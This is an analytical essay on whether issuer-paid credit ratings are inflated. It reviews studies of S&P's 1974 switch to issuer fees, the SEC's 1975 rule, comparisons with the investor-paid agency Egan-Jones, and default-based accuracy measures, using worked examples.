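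The most obvious threat to the comparison is the recession that followed the oil shock of 1973. Using Moody's as a control removes the recession's effect if both agencies marked down borrowers equally, but not if they reacted differently. Suppose S&P marked down weak companies as soon as trouble appeared, while Moody's waited a year. S&P's ratings would look low relative to Moody's in early 1974, and the gap would close by itself once Moody's caught up. This would also produce a larger change among weak borrowers, as Jiang and colleagues found.

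A difference in how fast the agencies reacted to one recession is unlikely to explain the whole result, because its effect should have been more temporary. S&P's ratings were lower over a period that began in 1971, well before the oil shock, and the two agencies' ratings were level over a period that lasted until 1978, well after the recovery. A stronger check would be to leave out the bonds sold in 1974 and early 1975 and see whether the gap still closes.

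The switch could also have changed which bonds appear in the comparison. While investors paid, S&P could rate whatever bonds its subscribers wanted to know about. Once issuers paid, a company that expected a low rating had a reason not to buy one. *Credit Ratings* notes that when issuers pay, companies "self-select into having a rating."

The gap between S&P's and Moody's ratings could close without any change in S&P's judgment if some issuers that S&P would rate lower declined to pay for its rating. For example, suppose both agencies rate ten bonds before the switch. S&P is one category lower than Moody's on three, one higher on one, and level on six, so the average gap is (−3 + 1) / 10, or −0.2. After the switch, ten similar bonds come to market, but two of the three issuers that S&P would have rated lower decline to pay. Among the eight bonds that still have both ratings, S&P is lower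 on one, higher on one, and level on six, so the average gap is zero.

This shopping might well be most common among weak issuers, who gain most from hiding a bad grade, and among large ones, who save the largest fee by going without a rating. It could therefore produce the same pattern across bonds that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest. One test is to compare the share of Moody's-rated bonds that also had an S&P rating before and after July 1974. If the share stayed the same, few issuers can have been dropping out. Another is to follow S&P's ratings of bonds it had rated before the switch, since issuers could no longer keep those bonds out of the sample.

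### Whether Moody's stood still

A control must also be unaffected by the event and by anything else that would move it separately. Moody's, the control here, had itself switched to issuer fees less than four years earlier. If it was still gradually softening its ratings in response, comparing S&P with Moody's would underestimate how much S&P's ratings rose, because Moody's ratings were rising too.

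Moody's might also have reacted to S&P's switch. Until July 1974, only Moody's needed to please corporate issuers. Afterwards it had a rival for their business and might have relaxed its standards to compete. S&P's rise would then again be larger than it looks. If Moody's had instead become stricter, perhaps to protect its reputation, the gap could have closed without any change at S&P.

To test whether Moody's reacted, Behr and colleagues compared bonds it rated between July 1974 and May 1975 with bonds of the same grade it had rated earlier. If Moody's had started to inflate its ratings, the later group should have defaulted more often, but it did not, whether they counted defaults up to 1986, 1987 or 1988. The later group was also no more likely to fall from investment grade to speculative grade, or to decline in Altman Z-score, a measure of financial health calculated from a company's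 accounts and share price.

In two of the three versions of the downgrade test, the later bonds were somewhat less likely to fall to speculative grade. This is weak evidence, unsupported by the defaults, that Moody's had become slightly stricter, which would mean that the design exaggerates S&P's rise. The test covers only eleven months of ratings and few of those bonds defaulted, so it is better at ruling out a large, immediate reaction by Moody's than a small or slow one.

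### The SEC's rule of 1975

On June 26, 1975, less than a year after S&P's switch, the SEC adopted the capital rule that introduced the NRSRO category. Behr and colleagues argue that the rule weakened the agencies' incentive to be accurate, because many issuers would now need ratings whether or not investors trusted them. They compared bonds that Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 with bonds it rated from July 1975 to December 1978, and counted defaults through 1987. The default rate was 2.18% for the earlier bonds and 4.28 percentage points higher for the later ones, although the later bonds had had less time to default. The difference was somewhat smaller between bonds with the same rating. It was 2.83 points when they also limited the earlier group to ratings that Moody's had assigned or changed since December 1971.

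*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, the published version of the study, reports that companies first rated Baa after the rule were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade than those rated Baa before it. A Baa rating is just above the investment-grade line, where a favourable rating is worth most.

Behr and colleagues repeated the test with false dates to check that they had not picked up a gradual trend. They split the 42 months before the rule in half and found no significant difference between the halves, then did the same for the 42 months after it. The change in Moody's ratings therefore seems to have happened around mid-1975.

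This makes it harder to use Moody's as a stable control, since 42 of the 54 months between S&P's switch and the end of 1978 came after the SEC's rule. The comparison may still be valid even if Moody's ratings shifted, because the rule also covered S&P. Suppose S&P's ratings rose by a measured 0.2 of a category relative to Moody's.

| Effect of the rule on Moody's | Effect of the rule on S&P | Effect of S&P's new fees |
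|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| +0.1 | None | +0.3 |
| +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The estimate is right if the rule softened both agencies' ratings equally, too low if it softened only Moody's, and too high only if it softened S&P's more. The last case is possible because the final rule called for ratings from two agencies, and this requirement may have benefited S&P more than Moody's. According to Petersen's figures, 35% of municipal bonds by value were rated only by Moody's around 1970, and 5% only by S&P. Issuers who now needed a second rating would therefore often have been Moody's customers, and S&P would have had a reason to give them a good rating, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

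Bonds sold between July 1974 and June 1975 can be used to separate the effects of the two events, because S&P had switched to issuer fees but the rule was not yet in force. The new fees are the better explanation if the gap closed during those months, but the rule is a serious alternative if the gap closed only afterwards.

Even this window is imperfect, because the agencies may have seen the rule coming. Behr and colleagues found no earlier news reports about it and describe it as largely unexpected, but Smith and Wright found that public discussion of the new capital rule began in early 1973. The SEC's first draft did not mention rating agencies, but during the consultation, firms close to the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the use of ratings compulsory. The exchange had required its own members to use ratings in their capital calculations for years, and its 1971 rulebook named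 S&P as an acceptable source. The SEC did not confirm which three agencies counted until a letter in March 1976. Official recognition came in stages, some of them before S&P changed its fees. The stock exchange's rule is the least troubling of these, because it applied both before and after July 1974.

The remaining premise, that nothing else changed at S&P itself in 1974, is strictly speaking false. The new fees brought money for analysts, contact with issuers and free publication at about the same time. Researchers can still measure the effect of the switch as a whole, but that effect reflects these changes as well as the change in who pays.

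### Separating inflation from information

If S&P was softening its ratings to please clients, that would explain why they rose and why the rise appeared where fees were higher and issuers weaker. The rise is harder to explain if S&P was simply learning more about each company. If its old ratings were right on average given the public facts, private information should have lowered some ratings and raised others, with little effect on the average. A general rise would also require that S&P had been marking companies down because it knew too little about them, or that companies mostly shared good news. Both are plausible, especially for weak companies that are hard to judge from outside, but less so for large borrowers, about which much was usually already public.

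The information reading does better with what happened later.

| Finding | If S&P was pleasing clients | If S&P was better informed |
|---|---|---|
| S&P's ratings rose to Moody's level | Expected | Expected only if S&P had been too cautious before |
| The rise came with higher fees or weaker issuers | Expected | Plausible for weak issuers, less so for large ones |
| Optimistic issuer-paid ratings preceded higher profits | Unexpected, unless agencies favoured growing clients | Expected |
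| Differences in ratings went with narrower dealer spreads | Unexpected, though free publication might explain it | Expected |
| Issuer-paid agencies predicted default better | Possible if grades rose but still ranked borrowers well | Expected |

The last row is compatible with rating inflation, because a rating can predict default in two senses. It can rank borrowers correctly, so that BBB companies default less often than BB ones, and it can have a stable meaning, so that a BBB carries the same risk from one year to the next. An agency can improve in the first sense while getting worse in the second, as Moody's partly did after June 1975. Companies with a given Moody's rating became riskier, but a Baa company went from 3.0 to 3.6 times as likely to default as an A company. Lower down the scale the ranking became less sharp, and a B company went from 4.7 to 3.1 times as likely to default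 as a Ba company. Both readings of S&P's switch could therefore be partly right.

The default rate of the bonds that S&P graded more generously after July 1974 would best separate these explanations. Suppose that 4% of BBB bonds and 12% of BB bonds default within ten years, and that S&P rated 100 bonds BBB under its old practice. After the switch it rates 125 bonds BBB, including 25 that it would previously have rated BB. If S&P raised these 25 to please the issuers, about three of them will default, and the rate for all BBB bonds will rise from 4% to 5.6%. If S&P raised them because it had learned they were as safe as other BBB bonds, only about one will default and the rate will stay at 4%. Subtracting the change in the default rate of Moody's Baa bonds over the same period would remove the effects of the economy, and of the SEC's rule if it affected both agencies alike. The test should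 concentrate on bonds with high fees or weak issuers, because those are the ones S&P raised.

Behr and colleagues ran this kind of test on Moody's ratings around 1975, but the question here requires the same test on S&P's ratings around 1974. Bonsall's results on default come closer and support the information reading, but predicting default better than a rival does not establish that each grade kept its meaning. The test is difficult in practice because few companies defaulted. In the example, the two explanations differ by two defaults among 125 bonds, a difference that chance could easily produce.

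## Issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same company

S&P changed who pays for its ratings only once, but researchers can compare its ratings with those of Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, every month. For each company that both agencies rate, they subtract Egan-Jones's rating from S&P's, then look for a pattern among the companies that S&P rates higher.

### What a fair comparison needs

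As in the comparison with Moody's, subtracting one agency's rating from the other's removes the company's true credit quality but leaves S&P's softening mixed with differences in strictness, private information and errors. Researchers also have to assume that Egan-Jones doesn't soften its ratings. That assumption is doubtful because Egan-Jones has conflicts of interest too.

Egan-Jones and S&P use the same scale and definition of risk, which helps limit the difference in their strictness. Moody's also considers how much lenders would lose in a default, so it might rate a bond higher than Egan-Jones does just because the bond has good collateral.

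But agencies that use the same letter grades can still weigh the same financial figures differently. Toscano (2017), in *Essays in Empirical Corporate Finance*, studied 700 to 800 American companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated between 2005 and 2014. Among otherwise similar companies, a 10-percentage-point higher ratio of long-term debt to assets was associated with a rating 0.7 of a notch lower at S&P and a full notch lower at Egan-Jones. Heavily indebted companies will therefore tend to have higher ratings from S&P than from Egan-Jones, whether or not S&P inflates its ratings.

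The two ratings must also apply on the same date, so researchers match them by month or quarter. But the agencies update their ratings at very different rates. In Toscano's ten years of data, S&P changed a rating 1,401 times and Egan-Jones 3,338 times. Any delay in S&P's response to news therefore still affects the gap between the matched ratings.

This can affect a whole sample when the economy turns. Egan-Jones made 322 downgrades in 2008, compared with 96 by S&P, and 403 upgrades in 2010, compared with 109 by S&P. S&P would probably look generous in the slump and strict in the recovery even if the two firms' analysts agreed about where every company would end up.

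Finally, the comparison can include only companies that both agencies cover. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from between 1999 and 2017 for 1,502 companies from Egan-Jones, 1,432 from S&P and only 502 from Fitch. Companies choose whether to buy a rating, so those with ratings from a given issuer-paid agency may be the ones that agency views favorably. This problem is probably smaller for S&P than for Fitch, because companies with two ratings normally have one from S&P, whereas a Fitch rating is optional for many.

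### Gaps and conflicts of interest

Strobl and Xia (2012), in *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation*, asked whether S&P was more likely to rate a company above Egan-Jones when it had a stronger reason to please that company. The abstract appears in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a web page on which the agency collects research about its own ratings. It reports three signs of a strong conflict that went with higher ratings from S&P:

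- The company had more short-term debt. It must keep replacing this debt, so it depends more on its rating.
- It had recently appointed a new chief executive or finance chief, who might change its financial strategy and perhaps its choice of agency.
- S&P had rated a smaller share of its past bonds, so S&P had more business to win.

A general difference in strictness can't explain this, just as it can't explain the uneven rise in S&P's ratings after 1974, but the features may matter for other reasons. Short-term debt and a change of management can both make a company riskier, and an agency that revises its ratings often might react to them sooner. This objection applies less to the share of past bonds rated by S&P, but ratings shopping could more easily explain that result, because a company that doesn't always hire S&P may do so mainly when S&P's rating is favourable.

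Strobl and Xia found no evidence that the three signs were related to bond yields. They suggest that investors may not have known about S&P's incentive to inflate. If so, issuers could have borrowed at lower rates than their credit risk justified, and investors would have borne the cost.

### Defaults among companies on which the agencies disagree

Badoer and colleagues ran several tests of whether the gap between S&P's and Egan-Jones's ratings reflected inflation. One of the three researchers, Christopher James, had worked for S&P as a paid expert in litigation, so the group had no obvious motive to find against the agency. They use "overrated" only to mean that S&P rates a company higher than Egan-Jones does, and "underrated" only to mean that S&P rates it lower.

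Among companies with the same S&P rating, the overrated ones had weaker finances and later defaulted more often than the rest. This counts against the idea that S&P's ratings were higher because it had private good news. If these companies had been safer than they looked, they should have defaulted no more often than others with the same rating. A looser scale at S&P doesn't explain the result either, because it would apply to every company in the comparison.

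Still, a second opinion is useful even when the first one is honest. If S&P and Egan-Jones each make random mistakes, a company that S&P rates BBB is probably riskier if Egan-Jones rates it BB+ than if Egan-Jones agrees, and probably safer if Egan-Jones rates it A-. But Badoer and colleagues found no significant difference in default rates between the companies that Egan-Jones rated higher and those on which the agencies agreed.

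They argue that this asymmetry is hard to explain without a conflict of interest. If S&P sometimes gives a BBB to a company it believes is a BB+, a lower rating from Egan-Jones may be a sign that S&P favoured its client. A higher rating from Egan-Jones is more likely to be Egan-Jones's own mistake, since S&P has no reason to mark a client down.

The asymmetry is less decisive than it looks, because default risk rises steeply as ratings fall. Suppose Egan-Jones's rating is equally informative whether it is above or below S&P's, and that each notch higher halves the default risk and each notch lower doubles it. The table uses invented numbers for three groups of companies with the same S&P rating.

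| Egan-Jones's rating | Companies | Defaults | Difference from the middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notch above S&P's | 1,000 | 10 | 10 fewer |
| Same as S&P's | 1,000 | 20 | None |
| One notch below S&P's | 1,000 | 40 | 20 more |

Chance alone would produce a difference of 20 or more defaults about one time in a hundred, and a difference of 10 or more about one time in fifteen. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, so they would report that Egan-Jones's pessimism predicts default and its optimism doesn't, although in this example both do. Settling the matter requires the size of the estimated difference on the optimistic side as well as its significance. An estimate close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would support Badoer and colleagues' reading.

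### Good customers and late corrections

S&P was also more likely to overrate companies that brought it more revenue, such as those that issued bonds often or had many bonds outstanding. It more often overrated speculative-grade companies and those near the investment-grade line, which have the most to gain from shopping for a better rating. The pattern resembles the one after 1974, when S&P's ratings rose for bonds with high expected fees or weak issuers.

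However, companies that sell many bonds also tend to owe a lot, and Toscano's estimates indicate that Egan-Jones marks companies down more for debt than S&P does. S&P could therefore give good customers higher ratings than Egan-Jones does simply because the agencies weigh debt differently. It is hard to tell whether fees influence how S&P weighs debt. S&P may sincerely believe that large, established borrowers can carry more debt, or it may have become lenient about debt because heavy borrowers pay most of its fees.

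Changes in ratings over time help to distinguish a lasting difference in method from ratings that were too high. Badoer and colleagues found that when S&P's rating started out more favourable than Egan-Jones's, it tended to move towards Egan-Jones's. They found no matching tendency in Egan-Jones's ratings. If the agencies disagreed only because of their methods, S&P would have had no reason to move. If both had made random mistakes, both should have corrected them, and S&P should have corrected ratings that were too low as readily as those that were too high.

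Slowness is still a possible explanation. In years when more companies decline than improve, a slow agency will catch up mostly by lowering its ratings. A 2003 study by Richard Johnson, which Egan-Jones also summarises, found that S&P's large downgrades followed a steady build-up of bad news that Egan-Jones's ratings had already reflected. This delay, too, could be due to either caution or reluctance to upset clients.

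Egan-Jones may itself have changed S&P's behaviour. Xia (2014), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive and informative after Egan-Jones entered the market, and attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation. If S&P took more care with companies that Egan-Jones also rated, the gap between the two agencies' ratings of those companies understates how lenient S&P would have been without a rival. Researchers can't measure the gap for companies that Egan-Jones has never rated.

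### When fewer stock analysts are watching

The tests so far compare companies that differ in many ways besides S&P's incentives. To change the incentives without changing the company, Badoer and colleagues used mergers and closures of brokerage firms, which employ analysts to forecast the profits of listed companies. If two brokers merge and each has an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm may keep only one. The company then loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

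This matters to a rating agency because analysts might expose an inflated rating. Badoer and colleagues take the argument from earlier work by Fong and others. When more analysts follow a company, their average profit forecast tends to be more accurate and less optimistic, so an agency that inflates the company's rating is more likely to lose credibility. That risk falls when analysts stop following the company, which leaves the agency freer to rate it generously.

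Badoer and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare companies that lost analysts in this way with unaffected companies that had the same ratings from both agencies. Relative to the unaffected companies, those that lost analysts became much more likely to be rated higher by S&P than by Egan-Jones, a statistically significant increase.

The broker-merger test is the study's best evidence that incentives matter. A broker's merger doesn't change the company's debt, its management or the number of bonds it sells, so the alternative explanations for the other tests' results mostly don't apply here. S&P's general strictness doesn't explain the result either, because the control companies started with the same pair of ratings.

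One objection is that losing analysts could make Egan-Jones's ratings less reliable or more cautious while S&P's stay the same. Egan-Jones works from public information, some of which analysts may supply, whereas S&P can ask the company's managers. Less reliable ratings would produce more disagreements in both directions, so one could check whether Egan-Jones also became more likely to rate the affected companies above S&P. Extra caution would be harder to detect this way, and one would have to see which agency's ratings had moved.

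Even if the result is entirely due to S&P, it measures the effect of weaker scrutiny on an agency that issuers already pay. The gaps might be smaller for this reason if investors paid S&P, but we can't infer how much smaller from the size of the jump after a broker's merger.

### What bond buyers made of it

Badoer and colleagues then asked whether investors trusted S&P's more favourable ratings. Novo (2021) explains the comparison in *Credit Rating Inflation in the Post-Financial Crisis Era*, a master's thesis that borrows their method. Suppose S&P rates one bond BB+ and Egan-Jones rates it BB, while another bond has the two ratings reversed. The bonds have the same average rating, so an investor who trusted both agencies equally would demand the same yield on each. A higher yield on the first bond means that investors give more weight to Egan-Jones.

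Badoer and colleagues found that yields were higher where S&P rated a company more favourably than Egan-Jones did. Strobl and Xia found no link with yields, but they looked at the features of a company that might tempt S&P to inflate its rating, not at the disagreement between the agencies. Both findings could hold, because an investor could notice that Egan-Jones had rated a company lower without connecting this to its short-term debt or its new finance chief.

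Investors who suspect inflation can't be sure which ratings are inflated, so sound companies bear part of the penalty. Badoer and colleagues found that some companies with favourable S&P ratings avoided the public bond market and borrowed instead from better-informed lenders, who could judge the risk themselves.

Novo found no such penalty on average when she applied the method to 1,372 bonds from June 2013 to June 2018. Investors may have regained confidence in S&P by then, or the bonds in her sample may have differed. In any case, a yield penalty measures how much investors trust an agency, and they could reasonably distrust one that is honest but slow.

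### When S&P is the stricter agency

In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings separately with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, although the evidence above might suggest that it would be more generous overall. Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither way of paying an agency produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

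The results for Fitch and S&P suggest that a study using only one issuer-paid agency could reach a different conclusion depending on which agency it used. If Fitch's ratings were on average 0.2 of a notch above Egan-Jones's and S&P's were 0.3 below, a researcher who had only Fitch's ratings would conclude that issuer payment raises ratings, and one who had only S&P's would conclude that it lowers them. The largest difference, half a notch, would be between Fitch and S&P, which are both paid by issuers.

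Fitch might look generous because companies buy its rating only when it is good, or because a smaller agency has to try harder to win business. The second explanation would be a real effect of issuer payment. Either way, the ratings of two issuer-paid agencies can differ by more than those of an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency.

The investor-paid side of the comparison is weaker still, because all the studies here use a single agency, Egan-Jones. If its analysts happened to be optimistic, investor payment would look lenient, and adding more companies to the sample wouldn't help. Badoer and colleagues also compared Moody's ratings with ratings implied by the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default. They treated this as a secondary check because swap prices respond to short-term forecasts and to how easily the swaps trade, and many rated companies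 have no actively traded swaps.

The result on accuracy is harder to dismiss than the one on strictness. Klement's *Are issuer paid ratings really better* describes how Qin and Zhou measured accuracy. They chose a cutoff, such as BB, and treated every rating below it as a warning. The hit rate is the share of defaulting bonds that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving bonds that had one. A very strict agency will catch nearly every default but raise many false alarms. Repeating the calculation for every possible cutoff gives a curve, and the more accurate agency catches more defaults at the same false alarm rate. S&P's curve was better than Egan-Jones's over both one and three years.

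This measure depends only on how an agency ranks bonds, so it can't detect uniform inflation. Favours to particular clients would lower an agency's score, because they lift some weak borrowers above sounder ones. If S&P had granted many such favours, it would have struggled to outperform Egan-Jones.

S&P could still have inflated ratings on a smaller scale. It has a larger staff and can question a company's managers, and these advantages may outweigh the harm from a limited number of favours. Badoer and colleagues tested whether a lower rating from Egan-Jones adds to what investors already know from S&P's, while Qin and Zhou tested which agency an investor should prefer if he could have only one. A lower Egan-Jones rating can add information even if S&P is the better single choice.

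Qin and Zhou did find one difference between the investor-paid agency and the issuer-paid ones. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was also more likely to reverse its changes. The issuer-paid agencies resembled each other in these respects. Some gaps between S&P and Egan-Jones must therefore come from temporary rating changes at Egan-Jones, so a gap for one company in one month deserves little weight.

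### Why the average gap keeps changing

Other studies have found S&P's ratings to be, on average, higher than, lower than and about the same as Egan-Jones's. Another master's thesis, Verhaegh's *Regulating Credit Rating Agencies*, found S&P's ratings slightly higher in 2014 to 2016, while Novo found no average difference over a period that includes those years.

| Study | Ratings compared | Period | S&P minus Egan-Jones, in notches |
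|---|---|---|---|
| Toscano | Companies, by quarter | January 2005 to June 2010 | +0.04 |
| Toscano | Companies, by quarter | July 2010 to December 2014 | −0.29 |
| Novo | Bonds, by month | June 2013 to June 2018 | About 0 |
| Verhaegh | Bonds | 2014 to 2016 | +0.15 |

All of these are small compared with how much the gap varies from company to company. In Toscano's data the standard deviation of the gap was about two notches, so disagreements of a notch or two in either direction were common. The largest gap was 15 notches, the distance from AAA to B-. A gap that large is more likely to come from an outdated rating or a mismatched company than from the effect of fees.

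With about 790 companies and that much variation, chance could easily move the average by a tenth of a notch, which makes the +0.04 indistinguishable from zero. The −0.29 is too large to dismiss as chance, so the gap seems to have shifted around 2010.

One possible cause is the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, a US financial reform that gave the SEC more power over rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings after the act, and suggest that the agencies were protecting their reputations. Allowing for companies' finances and a time trend, Toscano estimates that S&P's ratings fell by 0.45 of a notch after the act and Egan-Jones's by 0.18. She concludes that S&P became more cautious.

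S&P's average rating rose by about 0.13 of a notch between the two periods, but Egan-Jones's rose by about 0.45, which left S&P's lower. The fall in Toscano's estimates is therefore relative to an upward trend. Egan-Jones's burst of upgrades in 2010 suggests that it may simply have reacted faster to the recovery. Toscano tried to allow for this by adding economic growth and stock market returns to her model, and the shift remained. Egan-Jones may also have become more generous to frequent issuers for business reasons of its own.

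Whatever the cause, comparisons of the main studies should account for the period each covers. Strobl and Xia finished their paper in February 2012, so most of their evidence must come from before the act. Toscano found that before July 2010 S&P favoured companies that issued many bonds, but that it did not do so afterwards. Novo likewise found that from 2013 to 2018 S&P was no more generous to issuers with closer ties to it, although its ratings were still more likely to exceed Egan-Jones's on weaker bonds. A sample mainly from after 2010 would therefore tend to make S&P look stricter and less biased than an earlier one.

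Verhaegh's result doesn't fully fit this. He found that the amount of current debt a company had largely explained S&P's higher ratings in 2014 to 2016, which is similar to Strobl and Xia's result for short-term debt. He interprets this as S&P trying to win business from companies that would soon need new ratings. But the agencies seem to weigh debt differently, so the higher ratings could also reflect a long-standing difference in method.

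Counting bonds instead of companies can also change the average gap. Suppose nine companies have one bond each and identical ratings from both agencies, while a tenth has eleven bonds, all of which S&P rates one notch higher than the other agency does. The average gap is 0.1 of a notch across the ten companies but 0.55 across the twenty bonds. A bond-level average gives more weight to frequent issuers, which are the clients S&P has most reason to please. Toscano averaged over companies, while Novo and Verhaegh averaged over bonds, which may partly explain why their gaps for overlapping years are higher than hers.

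An average can also hide favours altogether. If S&P were one notch stricter than Egan-Jones with every company, but added two notches for the fifth of companies that pay it most, its ratings would still be lower on average.

| Companies | Share | Strictness | Favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clients | 80% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Best clients | 20% | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| All companies | 100% | −1 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

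Qin and Zhou might report that S&P is stricter than the investor-paid agency by more than half a notch on average. Badoer and colleagues might report that S&P rates only its best clients higher than that agency does, and that these clients would default more often than others with the same S&P rating. Real disagreements are more mixed. Novo counts a bond as inflated whenever S&P rates it higher. By that count, 1,754 of her 3,809 bonds were inflated at some point, by about 1.6 notches, although the average gap was roughly zero. Some of those higher ratings may be favours, but honest disagreement would also produce many of them.

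Dividing the bonds in Qin and Zhou's sample by how much business the issuer gives S&P could test the two main findings against each other. If S&P favours its best clients, its advantage over Egan-Jones in predicting default should be smaller among frequent issuers than among companies that rarely sell bonds. If the advantage were equally large in both groups, the case that S&P was giving lenient ratings to earn revenue would be much weaker.

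## Testing ratings against later defaults and frauds

When two agencies rate a company differently, researchers can sometimes learn which was right by waiting to see what happens to the company. If it defaults, the agency that had rated it lower gave investors the better warning. If its executives turn out to have falsified the accounts, the agency that downgraded it first served investors better. These tests let researchers compare agencies without treating Egan-Jones or any other agency as the honest benchmark.

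One default is weak evidence that a rating was inflated, because an agency that rates a hundred companies BBB expects a few of them to default. Researchers therefore score each agency's ratings across many companies.

### The accuracy ratio

The accuracy ratio measures how consistently an agency gave worse ratings to companies that later defaulted than to companies that survived. To calculate it, pair every defaulter with every survivor. A pair is correct if the defaulter had the worse rating and wrong if it had the better one. Pairs with equal ratings count as neither. Then

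accuracy ratio = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100%, and random ratings score about zero. The table shows five invented companies, two of which default.

| Company | Outcome | Rating | One notch higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | Survived | A | A+ |
| Railway | Survived | BBB | BBB+ |
| Airline | Defaulted | BB+ | BBB- |
| Grocer | Survived | BB | BB+ |
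| Shipyard | Defaulted | B | B+ |

Two defaulters and three survivors make six pairs. The shipyard had a worse rating than all three survivors, which gives three correct pairs. The airline had a worse rating than the brewery and the railway but a better one than the grocer, which gives two correct pairs and one wrong one. The accuracy ratio is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

If the agency raises every rating by one notch, as in the last column, the order of the companies doesn't change, so the ratio is still 0.67. But the airline's bonds become investment grade, and a fund limited to investment-grade bonds could have bought them before the default. The accuracy ratio therefore can't detect uniform inflation, except at the top of the scale, where a company raised from AA+ would tie with those already at AAA.

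The ratio can detect favours to particular clients, but only if they change the order. Raising the airline alone by one notch would leave it between the railway and the grocer. Raising it by three notches, to BBB+, would put it above the railway and cut the ratio to 0.33. In a sample of a thousand companies, even a small favour will usually lift a client past another company. Honest mistakes also lower the ratio, so a low ratio does not prove favouritism.

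Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, show that the accuracy ratio contains the same information as the area under the curve of hit rates and false alarms, the measure that Qin and Zhou used. The accuracy ratio is twice that area minus one. In the example, the area is 5/6, the share of correct pairs, so the accuracy ratio is 2/3. Their *Testing rating accuracy* (2003) suggests that the usual statistical tests need about 50 defaults to be reliable. Whether each grade carries the right amount of risk is a separate question, which Tasche calls calibration and which Behr and colleagues tested for Moody's.

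### Which agencies rank borrowers better

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sold its ratings to subscribers. They found that Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect default risk, and that the lag remained when they allowed for Moody's aversion to frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also had better accuracy ratios, which Cornaggia and Cornaggia consider the more important result.

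Moody's may have been at a disadvantage in that comparison because its ratings reflect likely losses as well as the risk of default. A company with weak finances and excellent collateral can deserve a fairly good rating from Moody's and still lower Moody's accuracy ratio by defaulting.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia also estimated the losses that investors could have avoided by following Rapid Ratings, as a measure of the cost of basing regulations and contracts on issuer-paid ratings. If a bond trades at $85 when Rapid Ratings downgrades the company and at $50 when Moody's does, an investor who sells on the earlier downgrade avoids a loss of $35. But somebody has to buy the bond, so most of that $35 moves from one investor to another. The cost to investors as a group is smaller, and comes from things like lending to weak companies at too low an interest rate.

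Chin (2015), in *Accounting Quality and Credit Ratings' Ability to Predict Default*, calculated accuracy ratios for companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. His data cover 1,058 companies from 1999 to 2012, 106 of which defaulted. He also tested a statistical model that uses only public accounts and share prices.

| Time before default | Egan-Jones | S&P | Model using public data |
|---|---|---|---|
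| One quarter | 90.5% | 84.9% | 96.9% |
| Four quarters | 79.2% | 75.7% | 86.3% |
| Twelve quarters | 65.2% | 60.4% | 67.4% |

Egan-Jones scored higher than S&P at every horizon. The differences up to three quarters before default are unlikely to be due to chance, but those at four and twelve quarters could be. Adding Egan-Jones's ratings to S&P's usually improved the predictions significantly, whereas adding S&P's to Egan-Jones's didn't.

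The two agencies' average ratings in this sample were within 0.02 of a notch of each other. But among the companies that later defaulted, Egan-Jones's ratings in the year before default averaged two notches lower than S&P's. General strictness can't explain that gap, because Egan-Jones must have rated other companies higher than S&P did for the overall averages to be so close.

This conflicts with Qin and Zhou, who found S&P more accurate than Egan-Jones. They scored bonds while Chin scored companies, and the studies cover different periods. Chin's sample also has only about a hundred defaults, so a few large failures that one agency happened to foresee could affect which agency appears more accurate. Neither result establishes that one way of paying for ratings produces better rankings.

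The model's success is awkward for both agencies, since anyone could have built it from public data. It has an advantage shortly before a default, when the share price has usually collapsed and an agency that values stability may not yet have reacted. But twelve quarters ahead, its lead over Egan-Jones was only about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

### Which agency moves first

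Moody's put Lehman Brothers on watch for a possible downgrade on September 10, 2008. Five days later the bank filed for bankruptcy, and Moody's cut Lehman's rating by ten notches the same day. Cases like this led researchers to ask whether investor-paid agencies react sooner.

Johnson (2003), in *An examination of rating agencies' actions around the investment-grade boundary*, studied companies rated BBB-. One-day downgrades by the officially recognised agencies tended to cover more notches from BBB- than from neighbouring grades. When S&P changed a BBB- rating, it moved towards the grade Egan-Jones had already given. According to the excerpts that Egan-Jones publishes, S&P's new grade was correlated with the one Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks earlier.

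Johnson suggests that Egan-Jones defined BBB- more narrowly than S&P did. If S&P's BBB- covers a wider range of risk, a declining company can stay in it for longer, and Egan-Jones will appear to react sooner even if both agencies learn the news on the same day. The wider grade may still suit the issuers that pay S&P, since they have much to lose from falling below it.

Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman compared Egan-Jones with Moody's across the whole rating scale, in a study summarized by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Egan-Jones downgraded issuers one to four months before Moody's did and upgraded them up to six months before. Moody's downgrades did not help predict Egan-Jones's. Moody's was also slower to upgrade, which suggests that protecting its clients was not the only reason for its delays. Beaver and colleagues attributed the difference to the agencies' roles. Moody's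 ratings were used in regulations and contracts, which gave it reason to be cautious, while Egan-Jones's ratings served only as investment advice.

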